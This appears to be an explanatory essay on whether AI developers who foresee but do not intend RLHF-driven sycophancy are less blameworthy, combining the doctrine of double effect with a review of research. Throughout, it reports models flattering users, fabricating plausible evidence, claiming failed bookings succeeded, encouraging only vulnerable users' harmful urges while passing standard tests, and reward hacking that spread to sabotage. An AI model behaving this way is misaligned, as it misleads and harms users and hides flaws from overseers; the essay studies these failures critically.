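# Foreseen but unintended dishonesty in reinforcement learning from human feedback

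## The question and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to give answers that people rate highly. People sometimes rate an answer that flatters or misleads them above one that is true, and training on those ratings can teach a model to flatter and mislead. Developers have known this for years and have kept using the method because it also makes models much more useful. Their position raises an old question in moral philosophy: how much does it count in someone's favour that they expected a harm but did not want it?

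Suppose two developers' chatbots mislead users equally often. The aiming developer wanted this result because it had worked out that flattered users come back, so it trained its chatbot to tell people what they hoped to hear. The foreseeing developer wanted a useful product and trained its chatbot on people's ratings to get one. It expected some of those ratings to reward flattery, but it went ahead anyway. The users of both chatbots end up with the same false beliefs. Is the foreseeing developer less responsible for those beliefs?

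The most developed argument for answering yes comes from the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic moral theology that many secular philosophers have since adopted. Whether the principle supports that answer depends on how the training works, what the principle permits, and what "responsible" means.

### How the training works

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first take a model that can only continue a text and train it on examples of good answers until it responds to questions. Next they collect comparisons, in which people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that developers use comparisons because judging between two answers is much easier than writing an ideal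 one. In their running example, two models are asked who the president of South Africa is. One answers "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the rater prefers that answer. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single score predicting how highly people would rate it. In the last step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

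The reward model's score stands in for the raters' choices, which in turn stand in for what the developer wants, presumably including truth. When training optimizes a proxy like this hard enough, the score keeps rising while the real quality falls. Lambert calls this "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward without doing what the developers wanted the reward to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe a simple case in which raters tend to prefer longer answers because length looks like thoroughness, so models learn to pad their answers with repetition and empty phrases.

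Sycophancy means affirming what a user believes or wants to hear when truth or sound judgement calls for something else. A chatbot that confirms a user's mistaken calculation is sycophantic under the definition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). Some researchers also apply the word to excessive praise or emotional validation where no fact is at stake, but the narrower sense is the one that raises the question of dishonesty.

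Wang and colleagues class sycophancy as a kind of reward hacking. The label fits in that the developer did not want sycophancy. It fits less well if raters really do prefer agreement, because a reward model that scores agreement highly has then predicted their preferences correctly. Shapira and colleagues accordingly treat a systematic bias in a reward learned this way as a product of the human feedback itself. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that people have this preference. Participants in its experiments rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who foresees flattery therefore cannot treat it as a freak accident, since it is one of the things people reward.

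### The principle of double effect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the core idea that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of bringing about something good, even though causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong.

The usual starting point is the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who asked in the *Summa Theologica*, *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?* Aquinas observed that one act can have two effects, "only one of which is intended". A person who fights off an attacker may save their own life and also kill the attacker. If they intend only to save themselves, the act is lawful, so long as they use no more violence than the defence requires. In the next article, on killing by chance, Aquinas is stricter than people who cite the self-defence passage tend to remember.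 He writes that a person who causes a death by doing something lawful without due care "does not escape being guilty of murder".

Scholars still argue about whether Aquinas was stating the modern principle. The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), argued that he was. Mangan was responding to a 1937 dissertation by Vicente Alonso, who held that Aquinas ruled out willing the attacker's death as an end but allowed it as a means. The dispute is over the Latin phrases for what lies within an agent's intention and what lies beside it, as Černý notes in a history of the principle. Weiss (2017) argues that for Aquinas it was wrong to cause the death of innocent people in any foreseeable way, intended or not. If Weiss is right, the passage can excuse harm to an attacker but not harm to bystanders or to a chatbot's users, who are not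 attackers either.

Whatever Aquinas meant, later theologians built on the passage. Mangan follows the line from Cardinal Cajetan, who applied the idea to the killing of innocents early in the sixteenth century, through a 1647 treatise by the Carmelites of Salamanca, to the manual that the Jesuit Gury first published in 1850. In Mangan's own version, a person may do something they expect to have both a good and a bad effect only if four conditions hold together:

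1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Gury illustrates the third condition with a lie. In the passage that Mangan translates, he says that one may never lie, even to save a life. Under this traditional, absolute version, a developer whose product succeeds by misleading people has no defence, however useful the product is. A secular version can sometimes allow harming people as a means, but require a stronger justification than the same harm would need as a side effect.

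The fourth condition is called the proportionality condition. According to Gury, the reason for acting must be stronger when the harm is more probable and when the act leads to it more directly. A developer who thinks flattery is possible but unlikely therefore needs a weaker reason than one who has seen it in every previous model.

Modern defenders add a precaution condition, which requires the agent to look for less harmful ways to achieve the same good and to try to keep the harm small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Michael Walzer, writing about war in 1977, with the demanding form of this condition, which requires agents to accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm they cause. Regretting the harm does not satisfy the requirement. For a developer, meeting it might mean launching later or releasing a chatbot that users like a little less.

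The standard illustration is a pair of bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the raid will also kill civilians nearby. Both want to win the war, both kill the same number of people, and the deaths are equally certain. Defenders of double effect hold that the terror bombing is wrong and that the tactical bombing can be permissible, because the deaths play a different part in each plan. If every civilian had somehow escaped, the terror bomber's plan would have failed, but the tactical bomber's would still have worked.

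A developer who aims at dishonesty loosely resembles the terror bomber, and one who only foresees it loosely resembles the tactical bomber. One can at least imagine bombing a munitions factory without hitting the houses around it. In preference training, however, a model learns to be helpful and to flatter from the same ratings, so identifying which of these effects the developer is aiming at is not straightforward.

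### What "responsible" means

The word "responsible" has at least four senses. A driver whose brakes fail without warning has caused a crash, and may be responsible in no other sense. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient is answerable for the loss of the leg, so the patient may ask for a justification, and the surgeon has a good one. Someone deserves blame when they have no adequate justification and no excuse. A person is legally liable when a court can punish them or make them pay, which under some rules requires no blame.

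Both developers are responsible in two of these senses. Each caused, or helped cause, its users' false beliefs, and each is answerable for them. Even the developer that only foresaw the false beliefs knew they were likely and chose to go on, so its users can fairly ask why. "Less responsible" therefore has to mean less blameworthy or less legally liable.

OpenAI distinguished some of these senses in 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made its model GPT-4o flatter people. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explained that desirable qualities such as supportiveness "can have unintended side effects", which is close to the language of double effect. Days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI again described the effects as unintended, but also wrote that reading user feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". These statements are consistent, because a company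 can deny that it aimed at a result and still accept responsibility for it. Neither statement settles how much blame OpenAI deserves.

The principle of double effect does not settle that either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says a common misinterpretation of the principle is that a harm is permissible simply because the agent foresaw it but did not intend it. Calling civilian deaths in a bombing "merely foreseen" does not show that the bombers acted permissibly or that they were not morally responsible for the deaths. Similarly, a doctor who treats kidney stone pain with a lethal dose of morphine may intend only to relieve the pain, but nobody thinks that intention excuses the doctor.

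The principle is about permissibility, meaning what an agent may do, and blameworthiness is a separate matter. Delaney, in *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, similarly distinguishes judging a person's character from judging their act. The difference between permission and blame causes no trouble if the foreseeing developer meets every condition, because it has then done nothing wrong, there is ordinarily nothing to blame it for, and it compares well with the aiming developer. But if it fails a condition, for example because it had an easy way to reduce the flattery and did not use it, both developers have acted wrongly, and Mangan's conditions give no rule for ranking their wrongs. Anyone who still thinks the foreseeing developer is less to blame needs a separate argument about how intention affects blame.

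The two questions understandably came to be treated as one. Mangan reports that the manuals of moral theology usually placed double effect among the principles of "imputability", the rules for deciding when a bad effect counts against the person who caused it. In that setting, permission to act and release from guilt were nearly the same thing.

### The steps of the argument

Spelled out in full, the case for holding the foreseeing developer less responsible needs each of these claims:

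1. Training on people's ratings causes models to give misleading answers, or to give more of them. If the cause lies elsewhere, the choice of training method is not what the developer has to answer for.
2. The developer foresaw this, as certain or at least as probable, when it chose the method.
3. The misleading answers amount to dishonesty or deception even though the developer did not intend to deceive anyone, and even if the model has no intentions at all.
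4. The dishonesty is a side effect of making a useful product, and not the means by which the product wins its ratings and its users.
5. The benefits are weighty enough to justify the harm, and the developer accepted some real cost in trying to reduce it.
6. The difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it affects what an agent may do. Many philosophers deny this, including some who care a great deal about intentions.
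7. The same difference affects blame, so that a developer who foresaw the harm deserves less blame than one who aimed at it. If the fifth claim fails and both developers acted wrongly, this is the only claim left to support a difference in blame.
8. The law also treats foreseen deception more leniently than intended deception, at least where the question is legal liability.

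## How preference training comes to reward dishonest answers

The first claim in the argument is that training on people's ratings causes models to give misleading answers, or more of them than they otherwise would. Chatbots trained this way do flatter their users, but this does not establish the claim, since a model could also pick up the habit from the text it was trained on before anyone rated its answers. Shapira and colleagues give the most exact account of how the ratings could have this effect.

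### From choices to scores

Developers usually fit the reward model with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score, r, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a rater is to choose one answer over the other:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. With a gap of 0.5, the higher-scoring answer wins 62% of the time, and with a gap of 2 it wins 88%. To fit the model, developers find the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. If raters choose one answer 62% of the time, the gap is the natural logarithm of 62/38, or about 0.5.

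This formula has no term for truth. The reward model takes both the user's message and the answer as input, so it can learn to score agreement highly when the user is right and poorly when the user is wrong, but only if the raters' choices follow that pattern.

### From scores to behaviour

Shapira and colleagues use β for how hard the training pushes towards high scores, against the penalty for drifting from the base model, meaning the model as it was before this stage. When β is small the penalty dominates and the model barely changes; when β is large the score dominates. The best trade-off between the two has a simple form:

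new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(βr) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In this ideal case, training only reweights answers that the base model could already have given. Each answer becomes more or less common according to its weight, e^(βr).

From this Shapira and colleagues derive how much the rate of agreement changes on a question where the user believes something false:

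change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) ÷ Z

Here A is 1 if an answer endorses the false belief and 0 otherwise. The covariance, taken across the base model's answers, is positive when endorsing answers have larger weights on average than the others and negative when they have smaller ones. Z is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive. In practice the theorem describes a tendency, because real algorithms only approximate the ideal optimum and use a reward model fitted to a limited number of comparisons.

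### An example with numbers

Suppose a base model endorses a user's false belief in 40% of its answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all endorsing answers have one score and all correcting answers have another. If raters choose the endorsing answer 62% of the time, the gap between the two scores is 0.5, so we can set the score at 0.5 for endorsing answers and 0 for correcting ones.

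At β = 2, an endorsing answer has a weight of e^1, or 2.72, and a correcting answer has a weight of 1. The endorsing answers contribute 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.09 and the correcting answers contribute 0.6, so endorsement's share is 1.09 / 1.69, or 64%. At β = 4, an endorsing answer's weight is 7.39 and endorsement's share is 83%. The right-hand column of the table shows the result if the raters lean equally far the other way.

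| β | Agreement when 62% of choices favour endorsing | Agreement when 62% of choices favour correcting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 52% | 29% |
| 2 | 64% | 20% |
| 4 | 83% | 8% |
| 8 | 97% | 1% |

The raters' opinions are the same in every row. Agreement rises past 62% because the algorithm optimizes for higher scores rather than for matching the proportions in which people chose. Although raters picked the correction 38% of the time, the model offers it only 17% of the time at β = 4.

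The effect also depends on what the base model knows. If it endorsed the false belief in only 1% of its answers, the same training would raise that to about 3% at β = 2 and 7% at β = 4. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly disappears when the base model is confident of the facts whatever the user says.

They conclude that optimization "can amplify but does not create" the bias. If endorsing answers and correcting answers had equal scores, every row of the table would show 40%. This conclusion only partly excuses a developer. The developer did not create its raters' preference for agreement, but it chose the raters, the method and the strength of the training. Without those choices, a mild preference among some raters would not have become a strong tendency in a product.

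The example leaves out a feature of real training that affects what a developer can foresee. Real answers of each kind vary in score, and at high β the few best-scoring answers count for far more than the rest. Suppose that every correcting answer scores 1, while 95% of endorsing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 5. Corrections score much better on average, and at β = 0.5 agreement falls slightly, from 40% to 39%. At β = 1 it rises to 67%, because the few high-scoring endorsements now outweigh the corrections. Shapira and colleagues show that such reversals can happen in either direction. A developer who trains a model lightly and sees no increase in flattery therefore cannot conclude that heavier training will be safe.

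### Where the preference for agreement comes from

The comparisons that matter pair an answer that endorses the false belief with one that corrects it. For each of these mixed pairs, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that a rater chooses the endorsing answer, which equals the score gap above, and then average the log-odds across the pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, endorsing answers have the higher average score exactly when this average is positive.

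Even if raters favour agreement in most comparisons, training may not increase it. Suppose nine in ten endorsing answers beat the correction 62% of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that it loses 99.5% of the time. Raters still choose endorsement in about 56% of all comparisons, but the absurd answer's heavy losses pull the average log-odds just below zero, so light training would reduce agreement. The connection can also fail if raters' choices do not fit the formula, for instance because they prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

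Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters choose an answer that endorses a user's false belief because it feels more supportive, even when they do not share the belief. Other raters may hold the same belief and choose the answer they think is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward such answers is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, since that person is most likely to share the misconception, but they have not tested this.

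### How often the scores favour agreement

To measure how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took questions from standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user doubts the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user in half of them and to be accurate in the other half. They then scored all the answers with publicly available reward models.

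The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was similar for three reward models of very different sizes and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer.

They then checked whether the gap predicted the effects of optimization. They used best-of-N sampling, a substitute for training that requires less compute, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher, but it fell on the rest, where the selected answers became more truthful. Because the second group was larger, it is too strong to claim that preference training always makes models dishonest. In a separate comparison across all the prompts, a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

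The 30–40% figure is rough, and the direction of the effect is better supported than its frequency. Instructing a model to be supportive changes its tone as well as its position, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may partly have been scoring the encouraging style. The reward models were also small compared with those that large developers use. Not every prompt contains a clear falsehood either. In one of the three that they picked at random as illustrations, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue.

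### What raters actually reward

Public reward models are only indirect evidence about people. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied human choices directly. They had first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all five. The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument when users claimed to like it than when users claimed to dislike it. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, and when users questioned Claude 1.3's answers, it wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time. Developers have long since replaced all five models, so these figures are out of date, but the study of the ratings is still relevant.

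The analysis used 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between answers that Anthropic collected for training. GPT-4 labelled the answers for 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful, assertive or in line with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. No single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

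Sharma and colleagues then tested the two against each other with 266 common misconceptions. They used the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 to score persuasive answers that endorsed the misconception and answers that corrected it. The endorsing answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsing answer still won 45% of the time. The 95% figure is probably so high partly because a polished argument was being compared with a short contradiction. Human raters without internet access tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters were judging answers to someone else's message, although some may have shared the misconception.

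Their results on optimization were mixed, as one would expect from the later theory. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat a user's mistaken attribution of a poem. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy, including the poetry mistakes. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have trained it away, but it remained after training with this one.

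Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, give the best reason to doubt that raters simply like flattery. They argue that earlier work often counted agreement as sycophancy even when the user was right. They first classified the user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and then used a language model to grade how far each answer endorsed it. They applied this method to three collections of human choices: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers to their own questions; and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

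The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but not by much. In HH-RLHF, it was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a correct factual claim.

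The collections differed most where agreement was inappropriate. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while in Community Alignment the difference was 2.3 points in favour of the less agreeable answer. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture that people are more biased when they rate answers to their own questions, although the collections differ in many other respects. The variation between collections also means that the bias depends partly on whom a developer asks and how, both of which the developer controls.

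A weak preference can still matter, because training amplifies it. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in about 59% of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a reward gap of about 0.36, which would take the base model in the worked example from 40% agreement to 74% at β = 4. This would not be a fair forecast, since the 59% mixes true claims with false ones and a good reward model might learn to tell them apart. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that it might not, because even when raters reward agreement for good reasons, the model can learn that agreement in general is rewarded. They did not test this by training a model on the data.

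### Answers that look right

Raters can also reward a false answer because they cannot tell that it is false. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes this worse. They worried that a model might earn higher ratings by becoming more convincing without becoming more accurate, because a rater with only a few minutes can judge only whether an answer looks correct.

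The researchers trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write code. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Its reward came from either a reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments or a general one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, the reward was whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because people checking code tend to write only a few simple tests. The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers to judge the reading answers and 10 students who could program to judge the code. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten per program, and both groups were paid more for correct judgements.

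| Task and training reward | Change in how often people approved the output | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. The evaluators' lack of effort does not explain it, since those checking code spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. In the reading task, the trained model fabricated more plausible evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, and the faulty ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

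Wen and colleagues called this "unintended sophistry". They contrasted it with intended sophistry, where researchers deliberately produce a misleading model to study it, for example by instructing it to deceive, training it to write insecure code when a trigger appears, or using a reward designed to be exploited. They also tested a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model with a deliberately planted trigger, but did little better than guessing on their own model. If this holds more widely, unintended dishonesty may be harder to detect than deliberately planted dishonesty, and a developer who foresees dishonesty without intending it has no reason to expect it to be milder.

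However, the main result is now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code and found that the training software had cut the passages in the reading task so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could only score whether an argument sounded good. The model being trained could therefore learn to be persuasive even when it had no way to work out the right answer.

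They reran the version with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passages, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50%, the same as guessing. When they restored the truncation but kept the newer model, accuracy was barely better than guessing, but they no longer saw the score rise while accuracy fell. So the missing text explains most of the failure to learn the task, and something else about the original set-up contributed to the reward hacking.

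Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study. They do not dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues responded that limited information is realistic, since real raters often cannot check long documents either. That is a fair point about the raters, but it does not explain why the model answering the question should be missing most of the passage. In the human study, people still accepted more wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues trained, but this is poor evidence about what competent RLHF does.

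The dispute also reveals a case that the labels don't cover. Chandna and colleagues suggest classing the result as intended sophistry because the set-up was unrealistic. But if the truncation was a bug, as they argue, nobody intended the model to mislead people. A developer who trained a product this way would be careless, which is different from intending deception or foreseeing it and going ahead.

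### Feedback from users

Developers can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from a chatbot's users for free. These users have a personal stake in the answers, which paid raters usually lack, and the model has information about them but none about paid raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model trains on those clicks. Carroll is also one of the three critics of Wen and colleagues, and the critics regard training on user feedback as the more dangerous practice.

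Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and let other language models play the users. They built four kinds of conversation:

- Users with a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, wanted encouragement from a chatbot therapist.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed and they could not see the error.
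- Users were undecided about doing something harmful and asked for advice.
- Users asked political questions in a way that revealed their own views.

Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage the harmful urges, play down the risks of harmful choices and agree with extreme political opinions. In the booking conversations, it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, because users who no longer wanted a ticket would not complain about the failed booking.

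They then made most of the simulated therapy users sensible, so that only a minority would reward harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from background information and encourage only them, while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and in the 2% case they showed none. A developer who relied on those tests would have believed the model was fine while it harmed the users least able to notice.

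Two attempts to prevent the behaviour gave disappointing results. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the behaviour, even when that data made up three quarters of the total. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead.

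Williams and colleagues ran no experiments with real users, and they concede that some of their simulated feedback was unrealistic, particularly in the advice conversations. Their study shows what this kind of training can produce when some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do. There is some evidence from a deployed product, since OpenAI attributed the problem with its GPT-4o update partly to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

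Models that learned a harmful habit in one kind of conversation also often showed it in others. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a more alarming case in 2025: a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to other misconduct that its training had not rewarded, including sabotage. The rewards in that study came from automated checks on code, not human preferences, so it does not show that flattery leads to sabotage. It still gives some reason to doubt that a model which learns to exploit one flaw in its reward will exploit only that flaw.

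### Causes other than human ratings

Many developers now have a language model do some of the rating, following written criteria. These criteria can encourage agreement, as human ratings can. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write criteria for attractive qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the criteria rewarded sycophancy anyway. Those for social harmony, for example, favoured avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

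They picked 20 qualities that seemed likely to cause this problem. For each quality, they trained one copy of a small model on criteria that promoted it and another copy on criteria that promoted its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposites. The difference is small, but it appeared for all 20 qualities and grew steadily during training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to nearly 3 after 1,000. One would expect this pattern if optimization were amplifying a bias already in the scores. For 20 qualities picked at random, the difference was positive for some and negative for others.

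Replacing the human raters therefore does not remove the mechanism. Doing so arguably puts the developer in a worse position, because the bias now comes from criteria the developer could have read before training.

Some agreement arises after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average. That is more than twice the difference that the 20 sets of criteria produced, although the two experiments used different models and are not strictly comparable. Without a profile, the models' rates ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Presumably all 14 had been through some form of preference training, so some developers have found ways to prevent nearly all inappropriate agreement, at least on this test, however much the ratings encourage it.

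## What developers knew, and when

Preference training can make a model flatter its users whether or not its developer knows about the risk. A developer who says it foreseeably risked flattery but did not intend it admits to knowing about the risk, but how much it knew can vary widely. It may have read that the method commonly produces flattery, or it may have seen its own finished model flatter people before releasing it.

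### Four states of foresight

A drug company may know that a certain family of drugs tends to damage the liver. It may expect its new drug to do so because the molecule closely resembles earlier ones that did. It may have seen liver damage in its own trial, or it may have run the trial without checking for it.

A chatbot developer can be in the same four states. It has general knowledge if it knows that preference training tends to produce sycophancy, a specific expectation if it thinks a particular model will probably turn out sycophantic, and an observation if its staff have seen sycophancy in that model's answers. In the fourth state, it has not looked for sycophancy in the model, though it often still has general knowledge.

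The difference between knowing of a general risk and observing the harm matters to the principle of double effect because, as Gury held, a more probable harm needs a stronger reason. General knowledge supports only a rough estimate of the probability. Once a developer has observed the harm, it is close to certain to occur if the model is released unchanged, and the developer has something definite to fix. A developer with no inkling of the harm does not need double effect, since it can plead ignorance, and the question is then whether it should have known. A developer that knew of the general risk and did not look cannot plead complete ignorance and has no evidence that the harm was unlikely.

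### The published warnings

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described the general problem, reward hacking, six years before ChatGPT was released. Its running example is an imaginary cleaning robot, which could close its eyes if rewarded for seeing no mess, or make more mess if rewarded for cleaning up. The paper suggested that reward hacking may be "a deep and general problem" and argued against blaming each case on an incompetent designer, because the same few causes kept recurring.

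Amodei and colleagues gave an example that resembles a thumbs-up button. Ideally, the designers of an office-cleaning robot would reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. That would take too long for every training example, so they use a quicker substitute, such as whether the user seems happy at first sight. Amodei and colleagues expected such substitutes to make reward hacking worse, and noted that problems of this kind often go undetected inside a larger system.

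"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) defined accidents in machine learning twice, once as "unintended and harmful behavior" and once as harmful and unexpected results. The two definitions fit the same cases as long as a problem is new. As warnings about sycophancy accumulated, it became harder for developers to call it unexpected, even if they still didn't intend it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) contained an early warning about the method that became RLHF. Researchers trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. When the researchers collected all the choices at the start and didn't update the reward model afterward, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and it kept the same rally going indefinitely. They concluded that people need to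 keep giving feedback during training.

More feedback does not help if the people giving it are mistaken. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the method to the public, Amodei, Christiano and Ray wrote that the method can lead to behaviour that tricks the evaluators. In their example, a robot was supposed to grasp an object while human evaluators watched through a camera. It learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp on screen. They fixed this instance by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

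Amodei and Christiano had also worked on the 2016 paper, so two of the people who developed the method knew about its characteristic weakness from the beginning. Still, the robot hand was a limited warning, because the robot made no statements and a better view of the scene was enough to solve the problem. A reader in 2017 could infer that a system would learn to exploit its evaluators' mistakes, but could hardly have predicted that a chatbot would tell people their business ideas were brilliant.

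*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that a researcher wrote about the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Perez and colleagues generated tests of model behaviour automatically in 2022 and found that larger language models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Developers therefore had reason to expect the problem to grow as their models did. The 2022 finding did not by itself implicate human ratings, but a year later Sharma and colleagues reported that some forms of sycophancy increase during reinforcement learning. In November 2024 Williams and colleagues warned about training on users' thumbs-up clicks.

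By April 2025 OpenAI also had a written rule against flattery. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, told them "don't be sycophantic". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes this instruction and the explanation that came with it. The facts in an answer should not change with the way a user phrases the question, and when a user asks for criticism, the model should act as "a firm sounding board" rather than hand out praise. The rule is evidence that OpenAI foresaw the problem, since companies seldom forbid behaviour they think will never occur. It is also some of the best evidence that OpenAI did not want the flattery.

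Developers can now foresee more than they could then. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) covers 13 model versions from five families, at every available stage from base model to release. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. The habit of abandoning a stated answer because the user objected was largely absent from the base models but appeared in every model after the later stages of training. Those stages include training on example answers, so the ratings may not be the only cause. Even so, developers who train a chatbot in the usual way today should expect this habit unless they act to prevent it.

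### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon noticed that the updated model praised almost anything. In one exchange that Georgetown Law cites, a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking so clearly.

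OpenAI published a fuller explanation a week after the release. It trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with fresher data and changes to the model's memory of its users. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had therefore been relying on one part of the training to counteract a tendency that other parts encouraged. But it wrote this afterwards, which does not prove that anyone understood the danger when they added the new signal.

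Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked experienced staff to talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good and the users liked the model, but some of the experienced staff said its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet turned them into release tests. It tested for deception and hallucination (making things up), but used the results mostly to track progress, not to block a launch.

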